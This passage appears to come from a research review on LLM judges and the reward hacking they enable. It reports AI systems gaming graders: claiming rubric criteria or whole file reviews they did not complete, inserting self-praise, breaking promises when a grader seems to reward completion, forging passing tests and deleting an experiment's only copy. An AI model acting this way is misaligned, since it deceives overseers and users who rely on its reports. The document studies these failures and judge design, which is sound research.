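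A follow-up message from a user is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, because the user may only be retrying the request. The study also covers prompts with some risk of harmful content, where a refusal often means the model is unwilling to help. An agent that reports an expired card has tried to help but couldn't, and users in Pasch's data were more tolerant of refusals that cited technical limits.

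LLM judges can score refusals higher than people do. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of refusals that draw on psychology, had an LLM judge and two human raters score 50 responses. The judge's scores for psychological grounding were 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than the two raters' scores. For relevance, the differences were 0.18 and 0.28. *PsychoSafe* suggests that the raters applied psychological theory in general, while the judge's scores reflected what was reasonable given how little the query revealed.

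Higher scores for refusals are weak evidence that a judge favors candor, because the judge might score other answers higher by the same amount. A judge that favors candor would raise the scores of honest refusals relative to those of answers that claim too much. *PsychoSafe* compares ratings of psychological grounding and relevance, which don't show whether a judge does this.

### AI work next to human work

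*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) shows general leniency in an older judge, GPT-4o. Several language models took the written part of a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o graded their papers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It scored every paper higher than the human examining committee did. It gave 90 points to the best paper, by Claude, and 85 to a much worse one, by the Polish model Bielik. GPT-4o and the committee broadly agreed on style and language but not on legal substance. Even with the correct analysis, GPT-4o overlooked many of the weaknesses that the committee noted.

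Leniency towards AI work is different from preferring it to human work. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks and held them to the standards it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard. A judge that preferred their work to an acceptable human version would usually be wrong.

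A preference for AI work could come from favoring familiar text or from failing to see the flaws. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra missed a serious flaw in its own work. The model set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A model that mistakes its own setup error for a result may well make the same mistake when it grades the report.

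The Remote Labor Index gives a direct comparison of human and AI judges. It measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, jewelry designs and advertisements, is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The developers tuned the judge's threshold to match the human acceptance rate of 3.3% on four earlier systems, then applied it to two newer ones.

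| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's acceptance rate for GPT-5.5's work was at least 11 percentage points higher than people's. It still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A threshold tuned on weaker agents may not suit stronger ones, whose failures can look more polished. The Center for AI Safety itself attributes the gap to the judge's limited skill with professional software.

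In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. To catch the fake, a judge has to be able to operate the 3D program, open the file and inspect the geometry. A person who saw only the picture could also mistake it for a picture of the model.

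## What does a model learn when it is trained on such scores?

A policy trained on an LLM judge's scores can learn to claim that its answer meets the criteria when it doesn't. Several research teams have observed this, mostly in small models that answer questions, so the evidence on agents is less direct. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, training can make a policy more or less willing to admit failure, and repeated runs of the same training recipe can give very different results.

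### Full marks for a missing derivation

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained open models to answer health and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gives no explanation for its marks. The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with rubric $r$ is

$$R(x,y,r)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,g_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge's mark $g_j$ is 1 if it considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise. One science question asks how the pH of water depends on temperature, and three of its criteria are worth 10, 9 and 4 points. If these were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and third would earn 14 of 23 points, or about 0.61. The formula uses only the judge's marks, so a sentence that convinces the judge that a derivation is present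 earns as many points as an actual derivation.

The baseline recipe had two stages. In the first, a larger model (the teacher) was given each question with its rubric and wrote answers meant to score well. A smaller model (the student) then learned to reproduce those answers without the rubric, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL) made responses with high rubric scores more likely.

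During the RL stage, the student increasingly described an answer instead of giving one. At step 600, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of its responses to science questions for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length. One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution and a partition function. The response included the statement that "the combinatorial count is first presented, followed by the partition function Z", along with claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It did not contain the derivation, but the judge gave it 1.000. The length claim was almost certainly false, because the judge could read at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. A model trained with the paper's other recipe answered the same question with explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

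Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions not to give credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The average score of all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Because only the 3,082 flagged responses were regraded, their scores fell by about 0.57 on average. A program then removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading, but this accounted for less than 0.02 of the overall drop.

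The judge could therefore detect most of the missing content when told to look for it. It had the whole answer both times, unlike a judge that sees only an agent's final report. The stricter instructions may also have lowered the scores of some adequate answers, so 0.404 is not an exact measure of the answers' quality.

The undeserved scores also made the reward less useful for training. The RL method was a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At step 600, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric score did not train the student to produce a real derivation rather than a description of one.

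### Why the other recipe produced few such claims

The paper's own recipe replaces the SFT stage. The student writes a response, and at each step the teacher, which can see the rubric, assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The student learns to match these probabilities. After the same kind of RL, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of the student's responses, and regrading lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

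The method largely guaranteed that stability, because unflagged responses kept their original scores and the average could have fallen by at most 0.017. A response that left out the derivation without using a telltale phrase would have kept its score.

Another comparison avoids this problem because a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded every response to a held-out set of science questions under strict instructions. With a 3-billion-parameter student, the new recipe scored 0.735 and the baseline 0.682. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.829 and 0.815. The new recipe still did better, but the gaps were far smaller than the one between the regraded scores of 0.889 and 0.404. Wang, Shi and colleagues don't give the training step for these scores, so the baseline models may come from a point before the claims came to dominate their responses.

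They suggest that the claims began with the teacher. In the baseline, the teacher was instructed to maximize the rubric score, so its answers may have contained assurances alongside real content. The student could have learned the assurances during SFT, and RL could then have reinforced them whenever the judge took them as evidence. In the other recipe, the student never learns to reproduce the teacher's complete answers. This explanation is plausible but untested. The teacher was also instructed not to mention the rubric, and nobody retrained the student on answers without the assurances.

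A second baseline run shows that the instruction to maximize the score was only part of the problem. In this run, the teacher only had to write a complete answer using the rubric, but during RL the student learned to write outlines of answers instead. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance but did neither itself, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a rule for detecting lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

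An outline doesn't claim that the work is done, so the judge may have been crediting any text that named the required content, whether as a claim or as an instruction. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar errors when they classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge marked a criterion as met but three stronger judges all disagreed. In 21.1% of cases the response matched only the general topic, and in 17.9% the judge inferred a statement that the response never made.

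Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked these errors during training. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, the stronger judges rejected 39% of newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence. The training judge's score for one model climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined.

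### A judge with a built-in bonus for self-praise

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell how much of a score a response deserves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a known undeserved bonus themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b_{\text{target}}$$

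$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary rubric score from an LLM judge, called "unbiased" only because it doesn't include the bonus. A second judge checks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and sets $b_{\text{target}}$ to 1 if it is present and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the chosen feature is self-praise, a response that scores 0.6 on the rubric and praises itself gets 1.1 in total, more than a response that scores 0.9 and doesn't praise itself.

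The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on health conversations from HealthBench. They counted reward hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the rewarded feature had become common among top-scoring responses. For self-praise, this was step 478 on VerInstruct and step 460 on HealthBench. With bonuses for particular words or for phrases that bless the reader, hacking started much earlier, between steps 68 and 116, in the runs where it started at all.

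Self-praise probably emerged late because it accompanied poor answers at first. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise in a successful response were 0.53 times those in an unsuccessful one on VerInstruct, and 0.57 times on HealthBench. Training that rewarded good answers would therefore have discouraged it. The features that emerged early were about equally common in good and bad answers. This pattern is only suggestive, because hacking occurred in just six runs, but it means that a short training run could miss a serious weakness in a judge.

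The model became less capable after it learned to praise itself. The table compares it with the starting model and with one trained only on the rubric score.

| Training data | Benchmark | Starting model | Rubric score alone | With self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | IFBench (instruction following) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Arena-Hard (general) | 10.3 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
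| HealthBench | HealthBench | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Arena-Hard (general) | 10.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |

The self-praising model did worse on its training task than it had before training. In the VerInstruct run, its Arena-Hard score didn't reflect this decline. Arena-Hard relies on an LLM judge that compares answers in pairs, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest this judge may favor some of the same shortcuts.

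Comparing early and late responses in the training logs revealed signs of the hacking. An LLM agent built to make this comparison, without seeing the bonus, identified when self-praise began in both cases to within six steps. A simpler monitor, which read a few responses from fixed steps and judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

Experiments with an injected bias show what can happen when a judge rewards self-praise, but they don't measure how often real judges do so. The bonus in CHERRL is large, and every response with the feature is supposed to receive it. A real judge might reward self-praise only occasionally, and a policy might then learn it more slowly or never. Even with the bonus, two of the eight combinations of dataset and feature produced no hacking.

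### Self-praise without an injected bonus

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports self-praise in a model that simulates the environments agents work in. Given an agent's command, the model predicts what the terminal or website would return. An LLM judge scored these predictions during training, and the model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into them and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

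This resembles an agent's false claim of success, because the invented text says an operation worked. The team based a tenth of the reward on programmed checks. It also had the judge grade predictable output by exact match, so praise there earned no reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't report how common the phrases were.

Wang, Hao and colleagues cite several earlier systems trained on rubrics or LLM judges whose developers reported exploits such as self-praise and a flattering tone. Developers of instruction-following models have also tried to block shortcuts in advance. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, the RIFL method from He and colleagues adds fixed criteria that penalize known failure modes. This description doesn't establish that the models had claimed to follow instructions they ignored. Self-praise is evidently a recurring problem, but these reports don't show what share of training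 runs it affects.

### A reward that doesn't depend on the report

Developers can avoid rewarding a model's claims by having a program check the answer and basing the reward only on the result. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested how this affects candor. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a small Qwen model that had already learned from examples to admit failed attempts. They then trained it with GRPO in 20 separate runs, rewarding only success at the task.

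The runs solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failed attempts in which they admitted failure ranged from 26% to 90%. The starting model's admission rate was 68%. Ten runs ended above that rate and ten below it, and the average was 63%. Training with a reward that did not depend on the report therefore made the admission rate vary widely between runs but did not reliably lower it.

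Models that didn't admit a failure often just ended their response. The models made outright false claims of success in 9% to 28% of failed attempts, depending on the run.

Very small differences in training could change the admission rate. In one experiment, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding but not the underlying mathematics. The admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of solved problems stayed between 33% and 46%. In another, they restarted training ten times from one saved state with different random sampling. These runs ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%, the widest range in eight such tests.

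Feng and colleagues found the same instability when they repeated the experiment with a sentence unrelated to admissions, "Thanks for the question". At first, the sentence appeared in the training examples with no rule for when to use it, and after RL its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. They then taught the model to use the sentence when a prompt ended with one marker and to omit it when the prompt ended with another. At the end of training, 19 of 20 runs still followed this rule perfectly. A behavior seems more likely to survive RL if earlier training has made clear when it should occur.

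Layout also mattered. In the Countdown examples, a blank line separated the attempt from the admission, and inserting one after a failed attempt made the model admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make admissions more consistent. A missing admission is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed its mistake.

Even a reward for success alone somewhat discourages admissions of failure, because GRPO makes every word in a response more or less likely depending on the result. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and solves three. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.375, so each solved attempt is 0.625 above average and each failed one is 0.375 below it. Honest admissions occur only in failed attempts, so training makes them less likely, along with the mistakes that caused the failure.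 Claims of success also appear in solved attempts, where training makes them more likely.

Feng and colleagues found this pressure against admissions in all 517 relevant groups they examined. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from blame raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. But larger follow-ups did not show that shielding reliably made runs more alike. The pressure also can't explain why half of the original runs became more candid than the starting model.

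Admission rates also varied widely with OLMo-2-1B, a small model from another family, ranging from 7% to 90%. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show this variation. The problems were short puzzles, so it is unclear how much the admission rates of real agents vary between training runs.

### Holding the policy near its starting point

Like several recent training recipes, the main runs omitted the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Feng and colleagues reduced the spread by restoring this penalty only for failed responses in the correct format, with a coefficient of 0.04. They called the method anchoring.

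| Setting | Spread in admission rates, compared with no anchoring | Average admission rate | Change in problems solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 47% | About the same | About −6 |
| Shortest path, 1.5 billion parameters | About 30% | Possibly lower | About −8 |
| Countdown, 7 billion parameters | 32% | Much higher | +7 |

The spread is the standard deviation across runs, and shortest path is a route-finding puzzle. In both settings with the smaller model, anchoring made candor more predictable but reduced ability somewhat. It also slowed learning, which accounts for about half of the reduction in spread in the first row. When Feng and colleagues compared anchored runs with unanchored runs that had solved as many problems on average, the anchored runs' spread was still 36% smaller.

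The larger model showed no such drawback in this one setting. The share of its failed attempts in which it falsely claimed success fell from 27% to 14%, and the share in which it did not mention the failure fell from 21% to 2%.

Part of the downside with smaller models may be hard to avoid. Penalizing only the words around the admission had no detectable effect, but penalizing only the failed reasoning before it roughly halved the spread. The model also has to change that reasoning to solve more problems.

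Anchoring the policy to the starting model preserves that model's behavior, so it helps only if the starting model admits its failures. Developers can also reward honest reports directly if the policy still produces some.

### Honesty that follows the grader

A policy may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning a stock phrase. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one selected example, the model returned 4 when a user asked for an odd number but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

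Researchers tested reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents about tasks that a constraint made impossible to complete honestly. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

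Each copy then got a coding task that it couldn't finish without a file-editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

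Before training on any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. It may already have learned to act as if completion is rewarded. The documents could also have affected the results by, for example, drawing attention to honesty in general. That might explain why the early version broke its promise less often under both beliefs than it had before training on the documents.

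Another set of experiments tested coding style choices unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader's supposed preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, the model increasingly followed the grader's as training progressed. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later versions had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents said.

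Training a model to cheat on tests can strengthen its tendency to act on beliefs about the grader. After researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to exploit its reward, the average effect of those beliefs on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that a second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less after such training.

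The public version of o3 had further training, so these results don't describe it. They do suggest that a lenient judge could affect more than the wording of reports. If a policy infers that its grader favors completion over honesty, it may break other commitments to finish. The low rate of 9% is encouraging because it shows that the same model can behave honestly, but the model may stop doing so when it infers that honesty isn't being graded.

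### Apparent completion in current agents

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* shows that agents often misreport unfinished work. Its file-review test, OverclaimBench, covered 12 models and used only file collections small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%.

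Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew to check further.

The figures come from only five demanding scenarios, which the researchers developed mainly by testing a Claude Opus model. Simpler sets of scenarios did not reliably produce the behavior.

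The paper hypothesizes that training rewards models for appearing to complete tasks. Reading hundreds of files takes much more work than claiming to have read them, and a grader that sees only the report may score an admitted gap below a convincing but false claim of full coverage. This hypothesis fits the results of the rubric experiments, but the paper doesn't test it. The most direct support it cites is OpenAI's own account that o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

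OpenAI reportedly responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. On OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews and didn't disclose the gap in another 45.2%. This doesn't show that the new training failed, because OverclaimBench uses a different kind of task and didn't include o3 for comparison.

The paper also offers an alternative explanation, that the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported. Rewarding finished work would then have been no different from rewarding a claim of finished work, so a model could learn to report completion and go wrong only on longer tasks. The Countdown runs suggest that false claims of success can also arise without being rewarded, since those models made them even though the reward never depended on what they said.

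Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the rates of false claims in finished models. They would need versions of a model from different stages of training, as in the o3 study, along with the graders' scores. If graders reward false claims, these claims should become more common on the training tasks as training continues, and should score higher than admissions that the same work is unfinished. If the training tasks were too easy, false claims should be rare on them and appear mainly on longer jobs, such as reviewing hundreds of files.

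## Can judges be made to check claims instead of believing them?

An LLM judge can check a claim if its instructions direct it to evidence that would look different were the claim false, and if it has that evidence. Better instructions cannot make up for missing evidence. Even a judge that has the full record and examines every step may accept an invented statement in the final report.

### Measuring detection against clean runs

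A judge that flags many faulty runs may also flag many correct ones. Mohammadi built a simulated support desk to check for this. A script handles each refund request correctly, from verifying the customer to sending the reply. Mohammadi created faulty runs by making one change to a correct run and replaying it, so that the tools' responses matched the change. The test used 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

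Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged:

- looking up the order again instead of reading the refund policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- paying a refund without checking eligibility
- paying an amount that the eligibility check had not authorized

In the fifth, the agent stops early and sends a holding message. In the sixth, it adds an invented promise to the reply, for example that a courier will collect the item tomorrow.

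A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which saw only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of each of the first four faults. It could not have detected any of them, because its input was identical to that of the correct run. Mohammadi therefore measures paired discrimination:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of matching clean runs flagged}$$

A value of 1 means the judge flags every faulty run and no clean ones, and 0 means it flags faulty and clean runs equally often. The table gives this value for two faults and two versions of the judge.

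| Fault | What the judge sees | Faulty runs flagged | Matching clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated order lookup | Request and reply | 17 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 0 |
| Repeated order lookup | Every step | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Invented promise | Request and reply | 25 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 0.16 |
| Invented promise | Every step | 9 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.18 |

The two versions of the judge are about equally good at distinguishing runs with invented promises from other runs. The reply-only judge flags more of the faulty runs (25 against 9), but it would have flagged most of them even without the promise.

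How often the reply-only judge flagged a run depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the order was too old, not refundable or someone else's. Faults that can occur only when a refund is due therefore looked easier to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, the flag rate on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ stayed at zero.

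### Better wording without more evidence

Mohammadi also told the judge to check each step but still showed it only the request and the reply. Δ was −0.01 on the four faults that don't affect the reply.

Looking for contradictions within the text doesn't solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to a judge that could not see the source of an answer. The judge made fewer false complaints, but the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. Like the false message about the kettle, the answers were internally consistent, even though they contradicted their sources.

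### Criteria learned from known outcomes

Developers can improve a judge's criteria by using past runs whose outcomes they know. Quinn and colleagues' method, RubricForge, starts with a general rubric and has a judge score these runs with it. A model then reads the misjudged runs with their correct labels and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success and failure. After several rounds, the method keeps the rubric whose scores best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs.

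For tau-bench, this produced five criteria, including that the agent fulfill the request with the customer's explicit confirmation and that its tool calls return no errors. The judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, then scored 62 new runs, of which 52 had failed. It passed nine of the failures with the general rubric and six with the learned rubric. The false-pass rate fell from 0.173 to 0.115, a drop of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe the drop as about half.

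The whole difference comes from three airline runs. In one, the booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up" and the agent reported a successful booking. The judge rightly failed the run, but the criterion listed for its verdict was customer authentication, which had nothing to do with the payment.

Three runs can't show that the learned rubric is better, because if the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same one a quarter of the time. Allowing for chance, the actual false-pass rate could be from about 5% to 23% for the learned rubric and from 9% to 30% for the general one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, not a significant change. On WebShop, a simulated online store, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

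With each rubric, the judge also rejected eight of the ten successful runs. Its graded scores had an AUROC of 0.485 with the learned rubric and 0.500 with the general one, so the scores did not separate successes from failures under either rubric. The false-pass rates were low mostly because the judge rejected nearly everything. A stronger judge might make better use of the criteria, but Quinn and colleagues did not test one. Adding four labeled examples to the general rubric raised the number of false passes to 17.

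### Which evidence helps

Giving a judge more material helps only if it is the right material. Kumar and colleagues varied what judges saw when checking written answers, but they did not test agent runs, so applying their results to agents takes some inference.

Giving a judge a correct reference answer can make it less accurate. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565 without the article and 0.769 with it, but adding a human-written summary next to the article lowered it to 0.618. The share of correct sentences that the judge flagged rose from 31% to 70%, probably because it flagged anything the reference summary had left out. But on questions with a single right answer, the judge did better with the reference answer (0.919) than with the source material (0.852).

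An ideal closing message, such as "Your refund is on its way", would probably be a bad reference for the kettle case because it resembles the false report much more than the honest one.

Irrelevant evidence can also lead a judge to make false complaints. In another test, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer when given no source, 7.5 when given the right source and 20.9 when given a source for a different question.

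The judge doesn't always need the whole source. When it saw only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full text. For the kettle, the refund call and its error message might be enough. But evidence chosen to match an agent's claims could miss work the agent skipped and never mentioned, such as reading the other 15 contracts.

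Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The share of errors the judge found fell by only half a percentage point. The stricter regrading by Wang, Shi and colleagues used a similar requirement, but for criteria that the judge marked as met.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model revises its work in response to a judge. The initial answers met 84% of their formal requirements, such as a word limit. After feedback from a judge that could not see those requirements, the figure fell to 70%. It rose instead to 87% when the model was simply told to revise, and to 88% after feedback from a judge that could see the requirements. Revisions based on the first judge's feedback satisfied 90 previously unmet requirements but violated 331 that the initial answers had met.

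### Reading every step

When given the full record and told to check each step, Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge flagged every instance of the four faults that don't affect the reply. It flagged none of the 100 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6%. But if the rate were 3.6% and only 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be wrong, even if it caught every faulty run.

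Showing the judge the record of steps mattered more than telling it to check them. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ on these four faults was still 0.69. It caught every unauthorized payment and every refund without an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Telling it to check each step raised Δ to 1.00.

The same judge rarely checked the reply against the steps. One reply included the invented statement "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. It caught all eight replies that promised an apology voucher, but only one of the 42 with other invented promises. A majority vote of three verdicts took three times as long and brought no measurable improvement, because the verdicts mostly had the same mistakes.

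Step checking was less reliable on runs by a real agent. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model handle 60 requests. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of these, along with four of the 47 runs the checker passed. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that read as if the agent had resolved the case. These are much like false successes, although the sample is small and the same model was both agent and judge.

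### Why checklists and specifications failed on tau2-bench

Advani's judges did much worse, even with a checklist or the full task specification. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | Mohammadi's support desk | Advani's tau2-bench sample |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | One inserted error per run | Agents' own failures, each ending in a claim of success |
| Correct runs | One six-step script with minor variations | Varied conversations with simulated customers |
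| Judges | Qwen2.5 14B for the main result | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini |
| Best result | Four faults always caught, no false alarms | AUROC of 0.640 |

The judges' general ability probably doesn't explain the gap, since Advani's judges included much stronger models than Qwen2.5 14B. But ability does matter within a test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 397 of Mohammadi's 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but didn't distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

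The faults are a more likely explanation. Mohammadi's judge had a written procedure that named each required step, and most of the inserted faults visibly broke it. The agent that changed the T-shirt orders missed only one order. To notice the missing change, a judge has to work out everything the customer wanted and compare it with everything the agent did. A judge that checks only whether each recorded step was reasonable could miss an action the agent never took.

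The results for invented promises support this explanation, because these are the closest of the faults in Mohammadi's test to a false claim of success. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC equals $(1+\Delta)/2$, so the step-checking judge's Δ of 0.18 on invented promises corresponds to an AUROC of 0.59, within the range Advani found. The tests agree fairly well when the fault lies in what the agent said.

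How well a check works may also depend on the record being checked. Long, varied conversations contain many harmless departures from any standard sequence, while Mohammadi's correct runs contain none. A rule requiring the script's exact order caught all 50 repeated lookups without flagging any clean scripted run. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the original checker had passed, mostly because the agent had handed the case to a human more than once.

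These explanations are conjecture, because neither study ran the same judge and prompt on both kinds of material. Inserting Mohammadi's faults into correct tau2-bench runs would test them. If the judge caught the faults there, the type of fault would be the main cause. If it missed them, the length and variety of the records would matter more.

### Verifiers trained to find the mistake

Finding the faulty step in a long run is hard even for strong general-purpose models. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in real agent runs. The best of six judges identified that exact step in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed runs at a computer terminal. Most failed runs in these two areas ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

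Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or incorrect. It first learned from written explanations of the human labels and then through reinforcement learning. For a failed run, the main part of its reward is

$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps it leaves alone and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps it flags. Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and three incorrect ones. A verifier that approves everything has $R_c=1$ and $R_i=0$. Averaging the two would give it 0.5, but multiplying them gives it nothing. A verifier that clears 24 of the correct steps and catches two of the mistakes earns about 0.59. The full reward gives this score a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.3 for a correct verdict on the whole run.

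Using Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro made the choice. Scout's lead over Gemini is about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On 500 software-engineering tasks, the success rate was 78.0% when Scout chose and 77.4% when Gemini 3 Flash did.

Scout also raised success on biology tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%, though its training had not included any. But these results come from choosing among attempts, which requires only that Scout rank a good attempt above a bad one. They don't measure how many false successes it would pass when judging a single run.

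### Inspecting the environment state

In Mohammadi's test, a programmed check of the final state would flag all 125 runs that ended with the wrong refund or no resolution, regardless of what the agent wrote. It would miss the other 175 faulty runs, in which the agent broke the procedure or invented a promise but still reached the right final state.

To catch the invented promises, a judge would have to turn each claim in the report into a separate query. To check "I cancelled your subscription," it would have to look up the subscription record, even though the customer asked only for a refund. Mohammadi did not test this kind of check.

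Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work properly. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing test. In one run scored as solved, the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free up disk space. A final check that tests only whether the requested program runs can't detect that loss. A judge with access to the environment can still miss a failure, as did the one that looked only at the made-up 12-row table.

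### The cost of strictness

A judge can approve fewer failed runs simply by rejecting more runs overall. The precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report imply the following error rates for four judges that read the full trajectories.

| Judge | Software: failed runs missed | Software: correct runs flagged | Terminal: failed runs missed | Terminal: correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
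| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 2% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 48% | 3% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 34% | 7% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 8% | 51% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures are easier to detect in terminal tasks, where the judges' F1 scores reached 88%. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct. But three quarters of the terminal runs had failed, so flagging every run would score about 86%.

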